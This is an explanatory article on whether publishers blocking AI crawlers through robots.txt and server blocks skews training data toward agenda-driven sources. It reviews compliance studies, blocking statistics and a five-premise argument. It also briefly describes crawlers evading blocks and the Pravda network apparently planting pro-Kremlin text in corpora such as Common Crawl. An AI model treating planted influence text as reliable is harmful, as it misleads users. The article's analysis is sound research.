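# Does blocking AI crawlers leave AI systems trained on sources with an agenda?

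## How web text reaches an AI system, and what blocking a crawler stops

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text. Much of that text comes from public websites and is gathered by crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. Publishers long put up with crawlers because the best-known ones belonged to search engines, which sent readers back. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies send back few visitors for the pages they take. Many publishers now tell AI crawlers to stay away. In August 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published instructions for refusing its crawler. By that November, 578,000 websites had rules that named the crawler, according to *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, an analysis of data from millions of sites.

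Reputable news sites block AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do, which raises the worry that the text left for AI training will lean towards sources that publish to persuade. A web page can reach an AI system's answers by more than one route, so whether blocking can have that effect depends on which route it closes.

### From a news site into a model

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes a story about a chemical spill. A reader's browser gets the story by sending a request to the newspaper's server. A crawler sends the same kind of request, but it also saves the page and follows its links. Each request includes a short label, the user agent. Operators who follow convention put their crawler's name in this label.

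AI developers run their own crawlers, but they also draw on Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Tobitt (2026) writes in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that Common Crawl has scraped billions of pages a month since 2008, and that developers have used the archive widely to train major models. The story about the spill can therefore end up in a training corpus (the text a model learns from) even if no AI company ever visited the newspaper's site.

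Developers first strip menus, adverts and code from the raw download. Then they remove near-identical documents, typically with software that computes a short fingerprint for each document and compares the fingerprints. If forty newspapers ran the same wire story, only one copy may survive, and it may not come from whoever did the reporting. Quality filters remove pages that are very short, repetitive or made up of keywords. Many developers also use a classifier, a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles text they consider good. These filters test how a page reads much more than whether it is true.

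The remaining text is used for pretraining. Software splits the story into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each wrong prediction, the training process slightly adjusts the model's billions of numerical weights. The model does not store the story as a document, though it can memorise passages that appear many times in the training text. The weights do not record which site led to a given adjustment.

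Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. This stage uses far less text than pretraining, but it can change how likely the model is to repeat what it learned earlier.

### Reading the page at answer time

The story can also reach a user without the model being trained on it. If someone asks a chatbot about the spill the next morning, the system can search an index of web pages or fetch the newspaper's page directly, then give the model the text along with the question. This is called retrieval, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

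Chen and colleagues tested the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), xAI (which makes Grok) and Google between September and November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused pages fetched for one user to answer another, and after a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for half an hour to a day or more. None of the services read text that appears only through JavaScript, so some pages go unread even though nobody meant to block them. If a newspaper corrects a story, the correction should reach answers that use retrieved pages within days, but an error that went into pretraining stays until a developer trains again or corrects it in some other way.

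Retrieval is growing fast. Chen and colleagues cite Cloudflare figures showing that page fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold on the company's network during 2025. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and sells tools for controlling bots. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers are fighting the wrong battle against AI*, calls the fight over training "basically dead", arguing that the threat to publishers' income now comes from retrieval. That may be right about income, but the assumptions in a model's answers still depend on training when it doesn't look anything up.

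### What a robots.txt file contains

A publisher puts its instructions to crawlers in robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of its site. The convention dates from 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, turned it into a formal internet standard. The newspaper's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ClaudeBot
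Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The two lines at the top name OpenAI's training crawler and Common Crawl's crawler, and the rule beneath them, `Disallow: /`, disallows every address on the site for both. The next group applies the same rule to ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, but `Allow: /press/` lets it into the press releases because the more specific rule takes precedence. The asterisk stands for every crawler that the file doesn't name, and `Disallow: /drafts/` keeps those crawlers out of only that folder.

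A crawler that nobody at a newspaper has heard of may read almost everything on its site. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that Known Agents, which sells bot-monitoring tools to publishers, tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, and that most English-language news publishers restrict only a fraction of them. Not every refusal comes from an editor, either. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that publishing software and search-optimisation tools generate at least a tenth of all robots.txt files.

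On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single line, `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training`, that will let a site refuse training by all four at once. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start recognising it on 1 February 2027 and Google in early 2027, while OpenAI has promised only "the coming months". Anthropic says on its help page that it began recognising the signal on the day of the announcement and is still rolling it out. Google will also use the line to keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages.

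All of this is voluntary. Koster and colleagues write in the standard itself that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

### Which block closes which route

AI companies run separate crawlers for separate jobs, and a site has to refuse each of them by name.

| Job | Crawlers | What a refusal in robots.txt does |
|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot (OpenAI), ClaudeBot (Anthropic), CCBot (Common Crawl) | Asks for the site's pages to stay out of future training text or, for CCBot, out of future additions to the archive |
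| Search | OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI), Claude-SearchBot (Anthropic) | Keeps the site out of the index that the chatbot searches |
| One user's request | ChatGPT-User (OpenAI), Claude-User (Anthropic) | Stops Claude-User, by Anthropic's account; may not stop ChatGPT-User |

According to OpenAI's documentation, the settings for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot are independent. A newspaper that blocks only GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot therefore stays available to chatbots when they answer questions. The next model may be trained on none of the newspaper's own pages and still quote that morning's edition. Blocking CCBot has the widest effect of the three because it keeps new pages out of every corpus later built from Common Crawl's archive.

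Companies differ on whether robots.txt applies to crawlers that fetch pages at a user's request. OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person sets off each visit. In December 2025 it removed earlier wording that said the crawler would comply, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Anthropic makes no such exception. Chen and colleagues compared these statements with the logs of two websites they controlled. Claude-User had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never requested the file, and the researchers traced no requests for it to xAI. Their test sites admitted every crawler, so the logs can't show whether a crawler would obey a refusal. The result is still consistent with what OpenAI says about its own crawler. xAI's crawler also presents itself as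 an ordinary browser, which leaves a site with no crawler name to block.

Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, explains that Google builds its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, from pages already in its search index. No crawler visits the site when Google builds a summary, so a publisher who wants to keep pages out has to use settings and page tags instead. Blocking Google's search crawler also shuts out Brave, the search engine that Claude uses.

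### What gets through anyway

Blocking a crawler affects only future collection. Fox notes that models keep what they have already learned from a site, and Anthropic promises to exclude only a site's "future materials". If the newspaper blocked every training crawler in 2024, its reporting up to then may still be in Common Crawl's older archives and in any corpus a developer saved.

The robots.txt file also governs only the site it sits on, so Anthropic asks owners to repeat it on every subdomain. When another outlet republishes the spill story, or a reader pastes it into a forum, the other site's robots.txt applies to the copy. This reduces the worry about skewed training data, at least for widely syndicated news, but helps much less with a local investigation that appeared in one place.

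Some publishers that block crawlers make exceptions for companies that pay them. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, now disallows all bots by default but lists more than 60 exceptions. Deck found three OpenAI crawlers on the list, and OpenAI has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. It would therefore be wrong to count such a site as closed to all AI companies.

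Some crawlers get around blocks. Deck cites Cloudflare's finding that Perplexity, an AI search company, used undeclared crawlers to evade robots.txt. Pachal describes bots that pose as Google's crawler, change their network address as soon as a site blocks them, or route their traffic through home devices to pass for human visitors. Even People Inc., a large American publisher with a specialist team, can't stop them all. Pachal draws on a report by TollBit, which sells a system for charging AI crawlers and so benefits when publishers worry about crawlers. The People Inc. executive quoted in the report later told Pachal that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic declare their crawlers and are not behind the stealth bots.

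### Whether crawlers obey

Few studies have measured whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt. Liu and colleagues ran a small test in 2024, in which seven AI crawlers visited their site. Six belonged to companies that had promised to respect robots.txt, and all six did. The seventh, Bytespider, ignored the file, and its owner, ByteDance, had made no such promise.

In a larger study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) observed 130 self-declared bots over 40 days on 36 websites belonging to their university. On one busy site, they posted three successively stricter versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. Compliance fell as the rules got stricter. Bots that gather data for search-engine marketing complied most, search-engine crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI assistants and AI data scrapers fell in between. AI search crawlers rarely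 checked the file.

This study is weaker evidence about training data than its size suggests. The dataset contains 1,225 page requests from GPTBot and 684 from ClaudeBot, compared with more than 121,000 from YisouSpider, a search crawler. The researchers also had to trust the name each bot gave, and they attribute some of the noncompliance to impostors using a reputable crawler's name. The two studies are compatible if the big developers' declared training crawlers mostly comply and many other bots do not. In that case, a block keeps text from developers who follow the rules, but not from those who scrape in disguise or buy from someone who does.

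### Blocking at the server, and in the terms of service

Publishers can go beyond asking crawlers to stay away by blocking them at the server. The server checks each visitor's user agent or network address and sends unwanted crawlers an error code, usually 403 ("forbidden"), instead of the page. *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes how Bay City News, a local news outlet in California, began actively blocking bots after they ignored its instructions. When People Inc. began refusing bots by default at the start of 2026, the number of different bots it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000.

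A crawler can get past a server's block by changing its name or address. A server that refuses all of a crawler's requests also hides robots.txt from it, and under the standard, a crawler that gets a 403 for that file may treat the site as having no rules. Anthropic warns site owners about this. Many publishers rely on Cloudflare to block crawlers. Lacsina reported in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* that Cloudflare introduced rules on 15 September 2026 that separate search crawlers from AI training and agent bots. According to Fox, choosing Cloudflare's "Block" setting for AI training also stops the search crawlers of Google, Microsoft and Apple, whereas "Disallow AI Training" leaves the site in search.

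Publishers also forbid scraping in their terms of service. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites work by Longpre and colleagues that documents rapid growth in both these clauses and robots.txt restrictions. The terms give a publisher a basis for arguing in court, but they don't physically block crawlers. If a site bans AI training in its terms but leaves robots.txt open, a crawler that follows only robots.txt will collect the text.

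### The disputes of 2026

Over the year, several large publishers moved from listing the bots they refuse to listing the ones they admit. Dow Jones switched in May. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported in June that Reuters and Time had done the same. The practice is still rare. Known Agents found that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers disallow all bots by default. Blocking AI crawlers in particular is far more common. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (Zyte, September 2026) reports that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites are off limits to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Zyte sells web scraping, which customers have more reason to buy when sites are hard to reach.

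Publishers are also trying to limit the copies of their pages that others hold. Euronews' *Why news publishers are blocking AI from accessing internet archives* (2026) covered the trend in May. Deck links to a Nieman Lab report from the same month that more than 340 local news outlets were limiting the Internet Archive's access to their sites. The Archive is a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine preserves old web pages, and the outlets worry that AI companies will use it to get material they can't take from the outlets directly.

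In June, Digital Content Next, a trade body that represents many major US publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop scraping members' protected content and remove what its archive already holds. Common Crawl publishes a register of owners who have opted out, which includes the BBC, The Guardian, Reuters and a single entry covering more than 900 news websites. Tobitt reported that the trade body questioned in its letter whether Common Crawl follows those requests and whether it deletes older material when asked. Deletion would go further than any robots.txt rule because it would remove years of past reporting from the archive as well as keeping future reporting out. It would not remove the copies that developers have already downloaded.

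## The argument that blocking skews training data, in five premises

The worry behind this argument is older than AI crawlers. Current Affairs' *The Truth Is Paywalled But The Lies Are Free* (2020) contrasted newspapers that charge their readers, such as The New York Times and the Financial Times, with free sites such as Breitbart and InfoWars. *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2024) applied the same worry to AI. Jarvis, a journalism professor, asked what happens when only propaganda, conspiracies, spam and lies remain free "to inform both citizens and machines". But a site can block AI crawlers without having a paywall, as The Guardian does, so the older argument about paywalls doesn't automatically apply to crawler blocks.

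NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of how trustworthy news sites are, made the strongest version of the claim about AI. Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024), in *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, checked the robots.txt files of 500 popular news sites for rules against seven AI crawlers. They concluded that AI models "must rely disproportionately" on low-quality sites, and that this helps explain why chatbots spread false claims. The robots.txt evidence does not justify so strong a conclusion, because a site counted as blocking if it refused even one of the seven crawlers, and only 23 of the 500 sites had low ratings. Brewster and colleagues also concede that nobody outside the AI companies can know which sources influence the chatbots' answers. NewsGuard discloses that it licenses its data to AI companies, so it benefits if developers doubt their sources.

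Academic researchers have mostly been more careful. Longpre and colleagues predicted in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that restrictions would tilt training data away from news and forums and towards older text. In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites. They wrote that the text open to AI models "may shift in unintended ways", but made no claim about how models behave. Steinacker-Olsztyn went a little further in Fast Company's *Misinformation sites have an open-door policy for AI scrapers*, saying that blocking could affect the models' reliability. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) that models may inherit biases "if AI model builders do not properly address the skew".

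Waight, Yang and colleagues write in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026) that traditional producers of high-quality text are making it harder to reach, while governments have long given theirs away to sway opinion. State-owned outlets have not faced the financial pressure that weakened the news business in democracies, which may explain why they "often do not paywall their content". The same reasoning applies to any large institution that can afford to give text away, and the researchers mention companies, interest groups and religious denominations.

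A version of the argument about retrieval has also circulated in Washington. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cited "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of their answers about three international conflicts. Leah Siskind of FDD argues in CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* that models select their citations by availability, and that credible outlets have made themselves unavailable. That may be true of citations, but citations come from retrieval and reveal little about what a model learned in training. FDD itself observes that the answers were often more balanced than the pages they cited.

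### The five premises

The full argument about training needs five premises. In these premises, an "agenda-driven source" is one that publishes mainly to move opinion or behaviour in the direction it wants.

1. Reliable sources withdraw their text from AI crawlers more than agenda-driven sources do.
2. Their withdrawal lowers the share of reliable text in what developers collect.
3. Copies of the withdrawn text, and other sources on the same subjects, do not make up the loss.
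4. A model trained on the changed mix gives less accurate or more slanted answers.
5. Developers do not correct for the change.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all five together only about a one-in-three chance. All five are empirical, although the first also requires a judgement about which sources are reliable, and the last is partly a forecast of what companies will do.

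Anyone can check most of premise 1, because robots.txt files are public. The premise would fail if the two groups of sites withdrew similar shares of their text, and it would weaken if agenda-driven sites blocked crawlers in ways that robots.txt doesn't show. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for such blocking by requesting home pages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. About a quarter of the sites in each group, reputable and misinformation, blocked ClaudeBot at the server, although the reputable sites were more likely to block both crawlers. The groups may also differ in ways other than reliability. Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* found that at the end of 2023, 79% of top American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 20% in Mexico and Poland. Some of the apparent withdrawal of reliable news may therefore reflect the higher rate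 of blocking among American sites.

To test premise 2, researchers have to compare the contents of a corpus with those of an earlier one. If the share from reliable sources has held steady while blocking spread, the premise is false, whatever the robots.txt files contain. The share could hold steady because crawlers ignore the rules, developers pay for access, or reliable sources that stay open publish more. A fall in the share wouldn't be enough to confirm the premise, since Common Crawl collects only part of the web and may have sampled different pages.

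Premise 3 is about facts more than articles, since syndicated news can remain available elsewhere when one newspaper blocks crawlers. A researcher could test it by listing facts that first appeared in outlets that block crawlers and searching a corpus for them. If nearly all of them turned up accurately in text from other sources, the premise would fail. But copying also spreads agenda-driven text. Waight and colleagues searched a Chinese-language training corpus for documents that shared long passages with news the state had scripted or curated. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site. Copying can make up for a loss of reliable text only if reliable text is copied faster than agenda-driven text.

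Premise 4 is the most expensive to test. A clean test would be to train two large models from scratch on mixes that differ only in what blocking removed, then ask both models the questions people really ask. If their answers were equally accurate and equally balanced, the premise would be false for those mixes. Waight and colleagues call such training prohibitively expensive. They ran a smaller experiment, in which they continued training an existing model on Chinese state-scripted news, and it then answered more favourably about China's government. But adding persuasive text may not have the same effect as removing the text that competes with it, which is what blocking does. Post-training could also hide a difference produced by pretraining.

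The most direct objection is to the last premise. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, told Fast Company that developers filter and weight their data, and that if researchers can identify untrustworthy sites, developers should be able to do so the same way. A developer could refute premise 5 by publishing its training mix and showing that it had restored the lost share. Few outsiders can check, because the companies keep these mixes secret. Some evidence suggests that correction has been incomplete. The Nature researchers note in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that companies could have excluded state-coordinated text, yet commercial models could still complete distinctive phrases from it.

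### Hard cases for "agenda-driven"

The definition concerns what a source is for, whether or not its statements are true. That makes some of its results uncomfortable.

Xinhua, China's largest state-run news agency, is an agenda-driven source because it belongs to a system that the state uses to guide opinion. But when it reports an earthquake, the magnitude and location are probably right, and the report may not persuade anyone of anything. The Nature study found a similar pattern by subject. Training documents that mentioned soccer or the weather matched state-coordinated text at about the same rate as the whole corpus, 1.64%, while the rate for documents on leaders and political institutions ranged from about 3% to 24%. More Xinhua text in a corpus would therefore raise its agenda-driven share, but a model trained on it wouldn't necessarily give worse answers about earthquakes.

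A drug company's press office is an agenda-driven source. When the company announces trial results, it wants doctors to prescribe the drug and investors to buy the shares. Every figure may be correct, but the company still chooses which one goes in the headline. An advocacy group that publishes a careful count of landmine victims to get mines banned is also an agenda-driven source. Current Affairs, an openly partisan magazine, says it has no paywall, even at some cost, because it wants as many people as possible to hear its views. Premise 1 relies on that incentive, which works the same way whether or not the views are sound.

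The public health agency is the most awkward case. If it exists mainly to get people vaccinated, it publishes to change behaviour and so falls under the definition, while an agency that mainly counts disease cases does not. Waight and colleagues concluded from a small side study of 41 vaccine schedules that health authorities, too, probably influence models' answers. Most people would welcome that influence. A rise in the agenda-driven share of training data is harmful only where the agenda makes answers less accurate or hides a real disagreement.

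A newspaper that blocks crawlers to sell access has a commercial interest, which is different from an agenda in this sense because the newspaper isn't blocking them to change what anyone believes. Blocking also doesn't show that a newspaper's reporting is good. Current Affairs' complaint about The New York Times was mostly that accurate facts led readers to misleading conclusions, and a model trained on more of the Times would presumably pick up some of those conclusions.

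Published research doesn't sort sources this way. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades outlets on bias and factual accuracy. Their misinformation group contains sites with poor factual records, and their reputable group contains accurate outlets near the political centre, so an accurate advocacy group belongs in neither. The measured gap is therefore between reputable and inaccurate sites. Extending it to agenda-driven sources in general requires the further assumption that sources which want an audience more than payment also leave their pages open to crawlers.

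Labels based on purpose are harder to agree on. FDD had its own regional experts classify each outlet by hand. They left out the BBC because it keeps its editorial independence despite public funding, but included Turkey's Anadolu Agency and Qatar's Al Jazeera. Al Jazeera was the most cited news outlet in the study, so FDD's figure of 57% depends heavily on one contested label. NewsGuard's list of 23 low-quality sites oddly included the American broadcaster MSNBC, which blocked all seven crawlers, behaving like other companies that sell news.

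A government that scripts news for its own citizens intends to influence them, but the text may later tilt a chatbot's answers even if no official thought about chatbots. The Nature researchers write that the mechanism "does not necessarily require intent", and in Good Authority they add that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence models in the past. They also avoid the word "propaganda" because people use it to attack media they oppose.

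### The arithmetic of skew

Skew is a change in the shares of a corpus, and one kind of text can gain share even as its amount falls. Suppose a corpus holds 90 units of reliable text and 10 units of agenda-driven text. If reliable sources withdraw 55% of their text and agenda-driven sources withdraw 4%, that leaves 40.5 units of reliable text and 9.6 of agenda-driven text, a total of 50.1. The agenda-driven share has risen from 10% to 19%, though the amount of agenda-driven text has fallen slightly.

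In general, with R units of reliable text and A units of agenda-driven text, of which sources withdraw the fractions r and a:

```
new agenda-driven share = A(1 - a) / [A(1 - a) + R(1 - r)]
```

The ratio of agenda-driven to reliable text grows by a factor of (1 − a)/(1 − r), here 0.96/0.45, or about 2.1. That factor doesn't depend on the starting mix, but the rise in the agenda-driven share does. On a subject where persuaders supply 1% of the text, their share would rise to about 2%, while on one where they supply half, it would rise to 68%.

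The two percentages are close to those of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found that 55.4% of news outlets with high factual ratings refused GPTBot, against 3.7% of those with low ratings. In these rates, a newspaper with a million articles counts the same as a blog with fifty, so the share of words withdrawn could be higher or lower than 55%. The example also equates a low factual rating with having an agenda. It shows how blocking can skew training data but doesn't estimate by how much.

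The result can be much smaller under different assumptions about the corpus. Most web text is neither news nor persuasion. If the example corpus also held 900 units of recipes, product pages and computer code, and nobody withdrew any of them, the agenda-driven share would stay at about 1%, while the reliable share would fall from 9% to just over 4%. Any skew would appear in answers on subjects that both news and persuasion cover, but not in an average over the whole corpus.

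Older text also limits the effect, because blocking stops only future collection. If a corpus draws equally on ten years of the web, with blocking only in the tenth, the agenda-driven share rises from 10% to 10.5%. It would keep rising as the blocked years accumulated, and faster if Common Crawl deleted publishers' past articles from its archive.

Premise 4 also leaves open whether a model's answers depend on the amount of agenda-driven text in its training data or on that text's share of the total. If the amount matters, the fall from 10 units to 9.6 should make the answers very slightly better. The argument works only if the share matters, or if developers fill the gap left by the blocked text. A developer that wanted to train on 100 units but could collect only 50.1 might use everything about twice. The model would then train on 19 units' worth of agenda-driven text instead of 10, so both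 the amount and the share would rise. If the developer filled the gap with licensed journalism instead, both would fall slightly.

### Skew, missing knowledge and planting

Two other harms often travel with skew in discussions of blocking, and each can occur without it.

Missing knowledge is the loss of good text, which can happen without skew. If reliable and agenda-driven sources both withdrew 55% of their text, the shares in the example would stay at 90% and 10%, but the model would lose more than half of what it could have learned from either group. It might have no information about a local corruption case, or describe last year's law as current. *Web Data Diminishes*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is mainly about this harm. It predicts that some web datasets will contain less and older material, and notes that well-funded companies can pay to get around the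 problem. *Consent in Crisis* warns of both harms, less fresh data and a changed composition. Retrieval helps more with missing knowledge than with skew, because a model can look up a recent event if it can reach a page about it, but a slant learned in training may affect how it reads that page.

Planting means adding text in order to influence AI systems, and it doesn't depend on anyone blocking crawlers. In the example, publishing 11 more units of agenda-driven text would raise its share from 10% to 19% even if every reliable source stayed open. If publishers who had blocked crawlers unblocked them, their text would dilute the planted text but not remove any of it.

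The network most often suspected of planting text in AI training data is Pravda, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl has archived the network's articles extensively. It attributes this partly to the network's robots.txt files and its sitemaps, which list a site's pages so that crawlers can find them. On their own, these files are weak evidence of planting, because any site that wants visitors from search engines has reason to publish a sitemap and let crawlers in.

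## Which sites block AI crawlers, and whether the collected text has changed

The first premise is that reliable sources withdraw more of their text than agenda-driven sources do. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this most directly, on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. They searched each site's robots.txt for 63 names that AI-related crawlers use, and counted a crawler as blocked only if the file disallowed it from the whole site. They fetched the files from seven locations around the world and kept the most permissive valid version for each site.

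Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones blocked at least one AI crawler. These percentages exclude sites without the file, which made up less than 4% of the reputable group and about a quarter of the misinformation group. Because a crawler may treat a missing file as permission, it makes more sense to count every working site. On that basis, the researchers' counts give about 58% for reputable sites and 7% for misinformation sites.

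Counting sites that block "at least one" AI crawler is still a loose measure, because a site that blocks only Perplexity's crawler counts the same as one that blocks them all. GPTBot and CCBot matter more for training data.

| Share of sites that shut out | Reputable, Sept 2023 | Reputable, May 2025 | Misinformation, Sept 2023 | Misinformation, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one AI crawler | 23% | nearly 60% | 4.6% | 9.2% |
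| GPTBot | 16.3% | 52.5% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| CCBot | 4.8% | 48.3% | 1.0% | 3.1% |

The share of reputable sites that block CCBot rose tenfold in twenty months. The share that block GPTBot rose earlier, reaching 52.8% by May 2024, and barely changed over the following year.

Two of the paper's other figures can't both be true of the same sites. In one place, about a quarter of reputable sites disallow more than ten crawlers, while in another, the median reputable site disallows more than 25. The percentages in the table don't depend on either figure.

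Only 3% of misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot in robots.txt, but server blocks turned it away at about a quarter of the sites in each group. Removing a quarter of both groups would leave the ratio between them unchanged, unless the reputable sites that block at the server were mostly the ones that already refuse crawlers in robots.txt. That overlap is barely above chance. Of the reputable sites that blocked both of Anthropic's crawler names at the server, 47% also disallowed both in robots.txt, while 42% to 44% of reputable sites in general disallowed each one. The researchers did not try CCBot's name, so nobody knows how often servers turn away Common Crawl.

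Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites among Chrome users blocked GPTBot and 9.5% blocked CCBot. A quarter of the thousand most popular sites blocked GPTBot, compared with only 4% of shopping sites.

They then checked 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). In this sample, 55.4% of outlets with a high factual rating refused GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with a mixed rating and 3.7% of those with a low one. GPTBot was also refused by 58.0% of politically neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

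The difference between left and right almost disappears under another measure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used partisanship scores for about 15,200 domains. Earlier researchers had calculated these scores by linking Twitter accounts to American voter registrations and recording which sites Democrats and Republicans shared. Among domains that both parties shared in similar proportions, 18.5% refused GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of domains with strongly left-leaning audiences and 7.0% of those with strongly right-leaning audiences. In September 2022, before the wave of blocking, balanced and partisan domains refused CCBot at nearly the same rate, 2.6% and 3.0%. The gap between balanced and partisan domains is therefore recent, and it doesn't depend on MBFC's ratings.

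### Newer counts

Brewster and colleagues published a NewsGuard count a year before these two studies appeared, and it is now useful mainly as history. It found that 67% of high-rated news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 37% of medium-rated sites and 9% of low-rated ones (two sites). Without MSNBC, low-rated sites would have blocked an average of 0.04 crawlers each. NewsGuard later removed a reference to The Epoch Times from the article because that outlet's score had "improved markedly".

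Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported that 79% of almost 100 top British and American news sites were blocking at least one training crawler in January 2026. A similar count in February 2024 found that 61 of 106 sites blocked at least one AI crawler. The publishers that still admitted every crawler checked in 2026 included Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report, but also The Independent and Politico.

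FT Strategies, a consultancy that advises publishers, examined 70 of them in July 2026 and found that 39 fully blocked GPTBot, while only 16 blocked the crawler that feeds ChatGPT's search. It chose the sample to show a range of practices, so the counts don't represent the industry as a whole. A block in robots.txt doesn't prove that a publisher's text is missing from a company's corpus. The Associated Press, one of the consultancy's cases, blocks GPTBot but has an agreement with OpenAI, and a publisher with such an agreement can deliver text through a private feed.

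For more ordinary newspapers, Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 51 of 100 sites refused GPTBot and 51 refused CCBot. Those figures are close to the May 2025 figures for reputable sites. The samples differ, but there is no sign that newspaper blocking has kept rising at its earlier pace. None of these three counts included misinformation sites, so they update only the figures for reputable sites.

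Few sites outside news block AI crawlers, and often nobody at the site chose the block. *Who sets the consent signal?* covers 3.4 million sites in five Central European countries in October 2026. The share of listed sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Shoptet, an online-shop platform, produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs by adding a line to its customers' robots.txt files by default. Default opt-outs like these mostly withdraw product pages and have nothing to do with how reliable a site is.

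### How much rests on the ratings

Both academic comparisons of outlets' factual records rely on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). Its staff rate mostly English-language outlets by hand, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the labels involve subjective judgement. They also left out outlets rated between the two extremes, which increased the contrast between the groups.

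MBFC's ratings may partly measure how professionally an outlet is run, so the gap in blocking could reflect organisation as much as accuracy. MBFC treats poor sourcing and little editorial transparency as marks of a questionable site. An outlet with an editor, a corrections policy and named reporters is more likely to get a high rating, and it is also more likely to have a lawyer and a web team who keep its robots.txt up to date. This hardly matters for premise 1, because the accurate text leaves the pool whatever the reason, but it does affect predictions, because a hosting company could block AI crawlers from thousands of poorly run sites overnight by changing a default setting.

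Errors in individual ratings are unlikely to explain the gap between 55% and 4%, because MBFC would have to be wrong about a very large share of its outlets. NewsGuard's separate ratings show a gap in the same direction, and so does the audience measure, which doesn't involve judging accuracy. Neither study reports separate figures for state media, company press offices or advocacy groups, so the only support for premise 1 in their case is still the argument from incentives.

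### Revenue at stake, reach sought

Most publishers that block crawlers have something to sell. The Telegraph's head of search optimisation said in Tobitt's article that publishers block because "there's almost no value exchange", meaning that AI companies neither pay for the text nor send readers back. Anthony Katsur, who runs IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body, argued at an event in London that nobody will pay for text that anyone can take for free, so publishers have to make it scarce before a market can form.

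Blocking in the news industry fits this account. The Reuters Institute found that by the end of 2023, 57% of the leading newspaper and magazine sites in the ten countries it studied blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 48% of broadcasters and 31% of outlets that started online. FT Strategies found that publishers that block no AI crawlers tend to be those that rely on reaching a large audience.

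A site that publishes to persuade has an incentive to let AI crawlers in, because a chatbot that repeats its claims widens their reach. Felix Simon told Fast Company he wasn't surprised that misinformation sites would want crawlers to visit. But a robots.txt file with no AI rules may also reflect limited awareness or technical skill, as Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues suggest. In most of their snapshots, the AI-related crawler that misinformation sites blocked most often was Huawei's PetalBot, an unlikely first choice for a site owner with a considered policy on AI training. Reputable sites seem more deliberate. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 of them went from allowing that crawler partial access to banning it completely.

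Popularity also explains part of the difference, because popular sites block more and reputable news sites are more popular on average. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable and misinformation sites blocked similarly among roughly the 10,000 most popular sites but differed below that. Of the 14 misinformation sites they could reach in that top tier, four blocked at least one AI crawler, about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general. A misinformation site with a large audience may well have advertising income to protect.

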